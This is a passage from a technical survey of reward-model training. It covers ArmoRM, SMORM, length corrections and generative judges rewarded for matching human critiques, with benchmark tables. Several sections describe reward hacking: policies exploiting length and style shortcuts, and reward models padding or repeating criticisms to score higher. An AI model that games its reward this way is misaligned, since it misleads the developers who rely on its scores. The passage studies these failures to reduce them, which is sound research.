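Training on ratings has a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure, which is that the regression model's scores have a fixed meaning. They typically stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The team's best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

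The team also got longer answers when it trained a policy against that best model, which added a further adjustment to the scaled version. With REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The policy did much better on a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that corrects for length, which the team takes as evidence that the extra text was useful. However, a language model judged that benchmark, and the result does not show how much longer answers would have grown with a reward model trained without ratings.

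### ArmoRM: 19 heads and a gating network

Fixed weights are awkward when prompts differ, because safety should count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for an arithmetic question. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 19 heads. Its labels come from eight datasets and include the five HelpSteer attributes, five UltraFeedback ratings, five ratings of code and a safety label. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the squared-error loss skips the missing ones.

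The team took the network under the heads from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and kept it frozen. They saved its hidden states and fitted the heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. This took very little compute, but training on the ratings could not change the shared representation.

A second small network, called the gating network, then reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It produces 19 weights *g*ᵢ(x), none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

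*R*(x, y) = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(x) *r*ᵢ′(x, y),

where *r*ᵢ′ is the output of head *i* after a correction for verbosity. The team trained the gating network on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss

−ln σ(β[*R*(x, preferred) − *R*(x, rejected)]),

in which β is a learned scale, unrelated to the penalty strength in policy training. The heads stayed fixed at this stage.

The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so all answers to a prompt get the same weights. Each head is linear in e(x, y), and a weighted sum of linear heads is also a linear head. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is therefore equivalent to a reward model with a single linear head whose weights depend on the prompt. The 19 named scores help a person understand the total, but they don't let the model compare answers in any way that such a head could not.

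ArmoRM still did much better than the reward model it was built on. Its overall RewardBench score, which here includes a fifth category at half weight, was 89.0, compared with 83.6, and its Chat Hard accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 65.1%. The frozen network must already have contained the features behind this gain, much as the bird classifiers had learned features of the birds before Kirichenko and colleagues retrained their last layer.

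The ratings may not have caused the improvement, though. The gating data included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions, which may explain much of the rise in Reasoning accuracy from 86.4% to 97.3%. A fair control would be a single head, with weights that can vary by prompt, trained on the same million pairs without any ratings.

#### The correction for verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity. Because the weights can't be negative, every possible combination would have inherited the bias. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's output:

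*r*ᵢ′ = *r*ᵢ − λᵢ *r*_verbosity.

It chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score across the UltraFeedback answers. With ordinary correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. For example, if a helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the verbosity score has one of 0.1, and they correlate at 0.7, then λ is 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.4. If one answer's verbosity score is 0.1 higher than another's, the correction lowers its helpfulness score by 0.14 more.

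ArmoRM's need for this correction is evidence that rating quality and length separately does not automatically keep length from influencing the quality scores. In the original HelpSteer data, which ArmoRM used, human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlated at only 0.26. The stronger correlation in ArmoRM probably came from the GPT-written ratings that made up most of its data, from the frozen features, or from both. The other 18 labels did not remove the length bias, so the team had to use the verbosity head to subtract it.

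The correction can also lower scores that were already accurate. Suppose a head measures quality perfectly, and quality and verbosity correlate at 0.5 in the reference data because better answers give more detail. If the two have equal spread, λ is 0.5, and of two equally good answers, the one that is a unit more verbose scores half a point lower. Even when the correlation across all prompts is zero, scores can still be biased among answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found with another length correction.

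Even after the correction, ArmoRM did far better on RM-Bench when the right answer had the more elaborate style. Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy as 82.5% on the easy split and 50.1% on the hard one, a gap of 32.4 points. Across seven reward models they classify as single-objective, the gap ranged from 31.0 to 45.9 points. The HelpSteer2-trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the smallest gap of the nine models, at 24.9 points, but it is by far the largest. Because the models differ in size and training data, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings.

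Developers who replace an ordinary reward model with ArmoRM also need to rescale its scores. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, reports that the scores of two answers typically differ by 0.02 to 0.10 points in ArmoRM and by 4 to 10 points in a single-head Skywork model. Without rescaling, a policy trained with the same penalty strength would barely respond to ArmoRM's scores.

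### SMORM: a preference head and attribute heads together

SMORM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, lets both kinds of label shape the network. Its loss is

−ln σ(*w*_Sᵀ[e(x, preferred) − e(x, rejected)]) + Σₖ (*w*ₖᵀe(x′, y′) − *r*ₖ)²,

with equal weight on the two terms by default. The first term trains the preference head *w*_S and the second trains the attribute heads. The rated answers y′ can come from a different dataset than the preference pairs.

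The model can score answers in three ways. SMORM-F uses the preference head alone, SMORM-L averages the attribute heads, and SMORM-M averages the preference score and the attribute score. SMORM-F is the best test of whether training on ratings improves the preference score, because it ignores the attribute outputs. With the HelpSteer2 attributes, a plain average also rewards complexity and verbosity, which HelpSteer2 left out of its own score.

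#### Accuracy on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained two base models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, each on two combinations of data. The smaller combination had 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback and about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2. The larger had 400,000 pairs and 240,000 GPT-rated answers from UltraFeedback. The table compares each kind of head trained alone with the same kind trained jointly.

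| Base model, preference pairs | Scoring head | Average, alone → joint | Chat Hard, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Preference | 64.2 → 71.0 | 37.5 → 44.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Attributes | 55.8 → 65.4 | 39.0 → 39.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Preference | 68.2 → 72.8 | 38.0 → 45.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Attributes | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.0 → 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Preference | 68.5 → 77.8 | 51.7 → 60.1 |
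| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Attributes | 66.0 → 79.9 | 60.1 → 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Preference | 76.3 → 79.8 | 52.4 → 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Attributes | 76.3 → 80.7 | 65.1 → 61.0 |

Joint training raised every average. The jointly trained preference head also beat the best version of GRM, the method that keeps a text-prediction loss, though by only 0.3 points with Mistral and 400,000 pairs. The attribute heads gained the most, partly because they were so weak when trained alone. With Gemma and 240,000 rated answers, they had been right 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

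On Chat Hard, Gemma's preference head gained about seven points with either combination of data, but at 44% and 45% it still chose the worse answer more often than not. Something that makes the worse answers look good must still affect its choices, though less than before. More than half of the rise from 64.2 to 71.0 came from a 15-point gain in Safety.

Joint training lowered the attribute heads' accuracy on Chat Hard for both Gemma and Mistral. The drop from 50.0% to 48.3% on Gemma means little, because accuracy was already at chance. On Mistral, the attribute heads alone had been much more accurate than the preference head alone (65.1% against 52.4%). Joint training narrowed that gap by lowering the attribute heads' accuracy to 61.0% and raising the preference head's to 55.3%. With a shared representation, ratings can improve the preference score while preference data make the attribute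 scores worse on the same kind of pair.

That comparison is harder to interpret because GPT-4 chose the correct answers in part of Chat Hard, and GPT models also produced the UltraFeedback ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that its best model came within 2.2 points of a leading rival on the human-labelled parts of Chat Hard but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Agreement with GPT-4's judgments could therefore explain some of Mistral's 65.1%, but not all of SMORM's gains, since the human HelpSteer2 ratings produced gains of similar size on Gemma.

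#### Extra labels or extra answers?

In these runs, joint training gave the model both more answers and more labels. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separates the two. In one test, Zhang and colleagues turned UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs, then trained with and without the original ratings of the same answers. In another, they used 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and only the HelpSteer2 ratings of answers already in those pairs.

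| Preference pairs and ratings | Average, preference only → joint | Chat Hard, preference only → joint |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, both | 52.9 → 56.4 | 40.7 → 43.4 |
| Skywork, HelpSteer2 | 65.8 → 69.6 | 60.5 → 62.1 |

The averages still rose by almost four points, so the ratings helped even without new answers. But the gains on Chat Hard shrank to 2.7 and 1.6 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.3 points. The additional answers may account for much of the larger gains on Gemma, although the change of base model could also explain the difference. The team could test this by turning the HelpSteer2 ratings into preference pairs and adding them to the baseline's training data.

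An 8-billion-parameter SMORM that combined its attribute heads with a gating network matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4 with 100,000 training examples instead of 1.6 million. SMORM may have needed so little data because of the high quality of the Skywork pairs it trained on, rather than because of joint training. The Skywork team's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1.

#### Style and content on RM-Bench

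Joint training raised the attribute heads' average on RM-Bench by 2.3 to 12.4 points, with Mistral reaching 64.4%. The preference head of the 3-billion-parameter model did worse, scoring 49.8% after joint training on UltraFeedback and 50.9% in a run on HelpSteer2. A model that chose responses by style alone would also average about 50%, and these averages do not show the gap between the easy and hard splits.

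Zhang and colleagues found that, in a model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings, the correctness head scored the right answer 0.32 points below the wrong one on the easy split and 0.32 above it on the hard split. On average, then, it gave plainer answers higher scores, and whether an answer was right hardly mattered. After joint training with 40,000 preference pairs, it scored the right answer higher by 0.43 on the easy split and 0.44 on the hard one, so style made almost no difference. The helpfulness head still gave elaborate answers higher scores, with the right answer ahead by 0.57 on the easy split and 0.28 on the hard one.

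This is the clearest sign in the SMORM results that joint training can make a score depend more on content and less on style. But it shows the effect of preference pairs on the attribute heads. Policies trained on SMORM-F depend on the effect of ratings on the preference head, and measuring that would require the same figures for the preference head trained with and without ratings.

#### Optimisation

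Zhang and colleagues then optimised against the reward models with a Gemma 2B policy, using PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n with n up to 405. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the results. For the in-distribution test, they trained the reward models on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. For the out-of-distribution test, they trained them on the Skywork pairs but still took the prompts from Unified-Feedback. SMORM's ratings came from HelpSteer2 in both tests.

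Within the training distribution, the gold score under PPO rose and then fell with the ordinary reward model and GRM, but kept rising with SMORM-F and SMORM-M. Under best-of-n with the Gemma reward models, the gold score fell as n grew with the ordinary model, levelled off with GRM, and kept rising with SMORM.

Outside the training distribution, SMORM built on Gemma again performed best under both best-of-n and PPO. ODIN, which gives length its own head, improved slightly under best-of-n but declined under PPO. With Mistral as the base model, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking, though SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

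The same tests included a version that trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. Its gold score rose steadily under PPO, but under best-of-n it did worse than the preference model alone because the weak attribute model made the averaged score worse. SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, so most of the benefit seems to come from the changed representation, and a developer can drop the attribute heads after training.

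GPT-4o also compared answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. It preferred SMORM-F's policy to the ordinary reward model's in 75.7% of cases with the smaller dataset and 71.3% with the larger. But the criteria in its instructions included "level of detail" along with helpfulness and harmlessness, so longer answers could have won because of their length.

To explain the ordinary model's failure, Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' answers with SMORM's attribute heads during optimisation. Only the complexity and verbosity scores rose for the policy optimised against the ordinary reward model, while all five attribute scores rose for the policy optimised against SMORM-F. These heads share a representation with SMORM-F, so higher scores from them are weak evidence that its policy improved. The verbosity scores are also hard to interpret, because the jointly trained verbosity head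 gave the more elaborate answers lower scores on RM-Bench.

### What the theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues support SMORM with two theorems. The first concerns the average attribute score, *r*_m, and the preference score, *r*_s. It states that

*r*_m ≥ *c* × *r*_s − ε

for every answer, where *c* and ε are constants. They take this to mean that a high preference score ensures respectable quality on the attributes, which would explain why SMORM-F does as well as SMORM-M.

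The main assumption is that preference scores and attribute scores are positively correlated. In the proof, this means the attribute heads must give preferred answers a higher total than rejected ones, on average. Good ratings satisfy this, but so do ratings that reward the same shortcut as the preferences. Suppose annotators prefer answers according to substance plus length, and every attribute rating, whatever its name, measures only length. Preferred answers are then longer on average and get higher ratings, so the assumption holds. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that an answer with a high preference score has at least a minimum length.

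The inequality also gives only a lower bound on each answer's average attribute score, so it doesn't determine which answer scores higher. For example, if *c* is 0.5 and ε is 1, preference scores of 4 and 3 guarantee average attribute scores of at least 1.0 and 0.5. The actual averages could be 1.2 and 3.0, making the second answer far better despite its lower preference score.

The floor's usefulness depends on ε. The proof's bound on ε includes a term divided by the square root of the representation's smallest variance in any direction. The representation has thousands of directions and barely varies along some of them. If the smallest variance is 0.0001, that term is 100 times as large as it would be with a variance of 1, and the floor can easily drop below the lowest possible rating.

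This proof doesn't depend on joint training. It takes the representation as given and finds the best linear heads for it, so the same inequality would apply to attribute heads fitted afterwards to a frozen network, as in ArmoRM. The link between features and ratings is a property of the data, and it exists whether or not a head learns it. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the guarantee disappears without trained attribute heads, because the term for this link becomes zero.

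The second theorem is the earlier argument about variance between training sets, which assumes that bias is close to zero. Its proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset determines a model's parameters. Each attribute adds squared terms, which can't be negative, so adding attributes never reduces the information. Word counts would add such terms too, so the argument applies equally to labels for quality and labels for a shortcut.

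The gold reward model may share the proxy's shortcuts. In the in-distribution test, both learned from the same dataset. The optimisation curves therefore can't show whether SMORM relies less on those shortcuts either. They show only that SMORM keeps agreeing with a preference-trained judge for longer than the alternatives do.

### Isolating the effect on a shortcut

A direct test would use problems with known answers, such as school maths, so that correctness can be checked without a gold reward model or an annotator. The researcher would build two training sets from the same pool of solutions. In the first, the preference labels are always right, but the correct solution is longer in 95% of pairs. In the second, length and correctness are unrelated, but in a fifth of the pairs where the longer solution is wrong, it is still labelled as the better one.

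On each set, the researcher would train the same base model with different auxiliary targets and score answers with the preference head alone.

| Auxiliary target | What a smaller gap between easy and hard accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | The baseline for the other rows |
| Correctness from the answer key | Clean ratings reduce reliance on length |
| Correctness as judged by annotators | Ordinary ratings help despite their errors |
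| The answer-key labels, shuffled among solutions | Any extra training task helps by limiting overfitting |
| Word count | Even a label for the shortcut helps |

Every version would train on the same solutions, which removes the advantage that SMORM had from additional answers. An extra run could prevent the correctness head from changing the shared representation. Its preference scores should match the baseline's, apart from random variation between runs, so a larger difference would suggest a bug in the code. Best-of-n selection, graded against the answer key, would show whether a smaller gap remains under optimisation. The researcher could also track length and confidence in the selected solutions.

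If the earlier toy examples are a guide, clean ratings should help on the first training set and much less on the second, where the preference labels themselves favor longer responses. If so, a developer with biased annotators would need to correct the preference labels or include the correctness head's output in the score, because most of the bias would remain if the head were trained without using its output.

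## Training on written reasons for a preference

Most recent work on written reasons uses generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one, because the verdict can then depend on the critique. Models trained only on whether their verdict matches the label often pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. Rewarding them for giving the same reasons as people improves their reasons and often their verdicts. But in one comparison of several such methods, the two earlier ones did no better than training on verdicts alone.

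### Critiques that feed a score

Early attempts kept the single numerical score. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques written by language models to the preference data, so that the reward model could use a critique when scoring an answer. The benefit depended on their quality. For a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised all five benchmark scores, while critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of the five.

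Critique-out-loud (CLoud) reward models, also from 2024, write their own critique of an answer and then score it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that these models' critiques are mostly a by-product of scoring, rather than advice someone could use to improve the answer.

In both designs the critique is an input to the score, whereas the attribute heads in the previous section only produce separate outputs. A critique that identifies the error in the €52 answer can therefore lower that answer's score directly. But, as with attribute ratings, the preference loss doesn't require the score to depend on that information.

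### Lucky verdicts

Developers usually train generative reward models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same pair of responses, each with a critique and a verdict. In outcome-only training, a judgment receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The same recipe works well for solving maths problems, because a bad method rarely produces the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduced the RM-NLHF method, points out that a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model can easily be right by luck. Suppose a model finds the decisive flaw in half of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts will be lucky. If it solved half of a set of maths problems and guessed among 1,000 possible answers on the rest, only about one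 in 1,000 of its right answers would be lucky.

RM-NLHF compared models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3 and counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. When a model's verdict was correct, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a reward model. These figures probably include some sound critiques that made different points from the human ones.

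Under outcome-only training, a shortcut can get more reward than guessing, and sometimes more than careful checking. Suppose the longer answer is right in 85% of the training pairs, and a model that checks the arithmetic reaches the right verdict 80% of the time because it makes mistakes. Training then favours written reasons such as "this answer is more detailed" over reasons based on checking the arithmetic.

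In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues compared human and model reasons point by point and observed this kind of decline. Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency, the average share of the human points that a model's reasons match, from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 data and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons about only style also became much more common.

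In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts whose critique misses the decisive reason. Outcome-only training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model's spurious correctness changed by only one or two points on each of three benchmarks, so a large increase isn't inevitable.

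### Rewarding the right reasons

To supervise the reasons, Wang and colleagues applied their point-by-point comparison during training. The reward model lists its reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them with GPT-5's checklist of the human points. The training reward is

outcome × average precision,

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

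Average precision rewards a list for containing the human reasons and for putting them near the top. At each rank where a reason matches, it takes the share of reasons so far that have matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is

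(1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69.

If the same three matches came third, fourth and fifth, after two empty remarks, the score would be only 0.36. A judgment that picks the right answer because it is "more detailed" scores zero if people gave other reasons.

The outcome is still necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

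R-Align uses a simpler rule. A grading model identifies the decisive factors in a reference critique and checks whether the reward model's critique names them. The training reward is 1 if the critique passes and the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise.

RM-NLHF rewards every correct verdict and adds a bonus λ, of at most 1, for a good critique. To earn the bonus, a critique must make main arguments that match the human ones with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of human arguments that the critique covers with the share of the critique's arguments that match human ones.

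| Training method | Right verdict, no matching reasons | Right verdict, matching reasons | Wrong verdict, matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | Up to 1 | 0 |
| Lai and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 | 1 + λ | 0 |

Reward models can exploit these rules too. The RM-NLHF team first rewarded only the share of human arguments covered, and the model learned to write far too many criticisms. F1 discouraged that, but later in training the model began repeating the same criticism. The team then instructed the grading model to check for repetition first. Average precision may have a similar weakness, because unmatched reasons at the end of a list don't lower the reward and any further match raises it. Wang and colleagues limited the list to five reasons in their tests but not in training.

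#### When the label is wrong

In every row of the table, a verdict that contradicts the label gets a training reward of 0. If an annotator preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one, a judgment that picks the short answer gets no reward, however well it explains the error. These methods can therefore change a model's reasons for agreeing with the labels, but they can't teach it to disagree with a biased label.

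Written reasons could help a developer find wrong preference labels. The checklist procedure discards vague remarks such as "better overall", so a pair may have no concrete reasons left. A developer could relabel or drop those pairs, but this could miss a wrong label if the annotator overlooked an error and gave a concrete reason for the choice.

### Effects on the reasons and verdicts

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with and without the reward for reasons, keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested the models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

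| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B, outcome and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B, outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30B, outcome and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each score has a sampling error of about two points, but the gains of 9.1 and 6.3 points are much larger. The gains on RM-Bench are smaller, and they are averages over the easy, normal and hard splits, so they don't directly show whether the models relied less on style. The largest gain for the 30-billion-parameter model was in chat, from 68.7% to 74.9%, while its maths score fell slightly from 95.9% to 95.5%.

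Even the outcome-only models did far better on RM-Bench than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which outputs a single score and averaged 70.1%. Some of that difference comes from newer and larger base models, but writing out a critique probably helps too, even when the reasons aren't supervised.

Supervision raised rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing. The creative-writing figures are the better test of whether the skill transfers, because they come from different annotators and a kind of task outside the training data. On creative writing, supervision mainly prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused.

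One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. The checklists may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to keep only points that identify a problem, so a reason that only praises one answer rarely matches any of them. The model learned to look for faults, which is useful when an answer contains an error but may be less useful when both answers are sound and one is better written.

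R-Align improved the reasons much more than the verdicts:

| Benchmark and model size | Accuracy, outcome only → R-Align | Spurious correctness, before training | Outcome only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, 8B | 72.9% → 73.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 14B | 75.5% → 76.3% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2, 8B | 89.2% → 89.8% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| RewardBench 2, 14B | 88.1% → 92.0% | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
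| PPE-Preference, 8B | 63.7% → 63.6% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| PPE-Preference, 14B | 65.7% → 65.7% | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Accuracy improved noticeably only for the 14-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2. If the critiques affect the verdicts, which a later section examines, better critiques may matter more on the unusual answers a policy produces under optimisation.

RM-NLHF also improved accuracy modestly. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks with the reward for critiques and 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores in its table average 63.4%.

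### Who writes the reference reasons

Because human critiques are expensive, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3, the model combined several annotators' comments into one critique. For datasets with only a preference label, it received the label and explained why the preferred answer was better.

This second method can make an annotator's shortcut look like a sound reason. Gemini-3-Pro was instructed to support the given label, even if the annotators had chosen a wrong answer, and to justify it by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting if the answers did not differ in substance. If annotators chose an answer for its bullet points, the reference critique may cite the bullet points as a reason to prefer it, and R-Align will reward a model for agreeing.

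In the benchmark tests, Gemini-3-Pro also judged whether other models' critiques matched its references. Its own critiques had the lowest rates of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, from 1.6% to 5.6%. That may partly reflect its ability, but in these tests a "right reason" is also partly one that Gemini-3-Pro would give.

The team compared Gemini-3-Pro's judging decisions with human ones on 53 correct verdicts from HelpSteer3 and found agreement at an F1 of 0.90. This suggests that Gemini-3-Pro can compare two critiques reliably, but it doesn't test whether the reference critiques it wrote were correct. During training, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did the judging instead, because so many calls to Gemini-3-Pro would have cost too much.

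Language models seem to judge critiques much more accurately when they have a human critique to compare against. The RM-NLHF team labelled 49 critiques as right or wrong by hand and tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Without a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared the main arguments with those in a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, especially for GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model.

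### Policies trained against these models

Lai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works for training a policy. Two existing models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within a point of each other on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B had much higher spurious correctness (59.0% against 40.0% on HelpSteer3). When the team trained a policy against each model, the training reward rose both times. On other tests, the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

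The team then used its reward models to train Qwen3-8B policies and tested the policies on eight benchmarks. In the table, "as released" means Qwen3 served as the reward model without further training. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and its score also counts towards the "other six".

| Reward model | All eight | WildBench and Arena-Hard | Other six | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
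| None (original policy) | 53.9 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 32.0 |
| 8B, as released | 58.1 | 63.0 | 56.5 | 35.0 |
| 8B, outcome only | 57.6 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 74.4 | 54.8 | 26.9 |
| 14B, as released | 59.1 | 67.4 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
| 14B, outcome only | 59.4 | 72.0 | 55.1 | 31.6 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 76.4 | 56.8 | 31.6 |

R-Align has the best overall average at both model sizes, but most of its advantage comes from WildBench and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the general quality of the answers. On the other six benchmarks, the policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter R-Align model did slightly worse than the original policy. Its IFBench score fell by 5.1 points, more than with outcome-only training. The judges on WildBench and Arena-Hard may score answers in some of the same ways as the reward model, so some of the gains there could come from reward hacking.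 The results for the 14-billion-parameter version are more convincing because it beat outcome-only training on both groups of benchmarks and hardly changed the IFBench score.

All of these runs also penalised answers much longer than a reference answer, so they can't show whether better reasons would have controlled length without the penalty.

#### Do good reasons predict good policies?

Lai and colleagues tested how closely two measures of their reward models on HelpSteer3 tracked policy quality. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' average score, while the share of all pairs on which the model got both the verdict and the reason right had a correlation of 0.95.

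The published scores are consistent with a comparison of only seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could reflect anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. RRM-32B also strongly affects the result, because its accuracy was ordinary but the policy trained with it was very poor. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the combined measure. On the other two benchmarks, they are about 0.65 for accuracy and between 0.81 and 0.92 for the combined measure.

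Checking reasons therefore seems to add information, but accuracy is more useful than the original figures suggest. The strongest argument for checking reasons is RRM-32B, whose accuracy did not indicate a problem. Establishing how often this happens would require testing more reward models like it.

#### Selection with known answers

RM-NLHF includes a test that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The team used its 7-billion-parameter reward models to select the best of several answers to maths and programming problems, then checked those answers against known solutions or unit tests.

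| Answers per problem | Code, outcome only | Code, RM-NLHF | Maths, outcome only | Maths, RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 77.1% | 77.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

In code, selecting answers with the outcome-only model was no better than picking one at random, even with eight to choose from. The model trained on critiques gained nine points. The final difference of 11 points is well outside the sampling error, although the code benchmark has only 164 problems. In maths, both models helped and the difference between them was small.

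This is some of the best evidence that training a reward model on written reasons can make it respond more to substance. But it covers only mild optimisation, because choosing from eight answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.2.

In a short run of reinforcement learning, the policy trained against RM-NLHF also wrote shorter answers than the one trained against the outcome-only model. It won 52% of comparisons between the two and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges. A preference for long answers can't explain why the judges favored it, but other preferences they share could.

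Wang and colleagues reported gains for policies too, but only on Arena-Hard. The creative writing score rose from 62.0% with the outcome-only reward model to 69.1% with supervised reasons. The score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

### Extending a small set of human critiques

Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so developers need a way to use the few available ones more widely. The RM-NLHF team tried rewarding reasons on half of the HelpSteer3 pairs, using human critiques, and only verdicts on the other half. The model did worse than when it was rewarded only for verdicts on all the pairs. The team attributes this to the inconsistent rewards.

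Its solution was to train a second model to predict the reward a critique would receive if compared with a human one. This scorer learns from the pairs with human critiques and then rates critiques of the remaining pairs. It needs regular updates because the reward model's critiques change during training, which makes a fixed scorer less accurate. In the main experiment, about 36,000 of 164,000 pairs had human critiques. With the scoring running in parallel, each training step took 26% longer than in outcome-only training for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

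Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number discards most of what a human critique contains. Their method trains one helper model to list one to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper checks the reward model's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique's score is

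2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique scores 4/7, or 0.57, if it covers two points correctly, omits one and misstates another. If it had omitted the misstated point too, it would score 0.67. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus half the critique's score for a right one, so the critique with the misstatement would receive 1.29 if its verdict were right.

EnGRICH also uses the list of points when all eight of the model's judgments on a pair are wrong. Reinforcement learning needs some judgments to score higher than others, so the model would otherwise learn nothing from that pair. EnGRICH gives the model one of its critiques along with the marked points, but not the right verdict, and prompts it to revise the critique. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the original and the model can learn from it.

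The helper that lists the points learns from human critiques at first, then continues to learn during training. When a pair has a human critique, the helper's list should rank the reward model's critiques in the same order as a list based on that human critique would. For other pairs, the list should give higher scores to critiques that led to the right verdict.

This last step may reintroduce biases from the preference labels. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, critiques that praise detail will more often accompany verdicts that match the labels. A list that includes "gives more detail" then ranks those critiques correctly, and the helper earns a reward for writing it. Continued training on human critiques may limit the problem but can't rule it out.

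### Comparing the methods

Li and colleagues also compared EnGRICH with earlier methods on the same base models. Their training data had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks and shows RM-Bench separately.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, RM-Bench | Gemma3-12B, average | Gemma3-12B, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
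| None | 0 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
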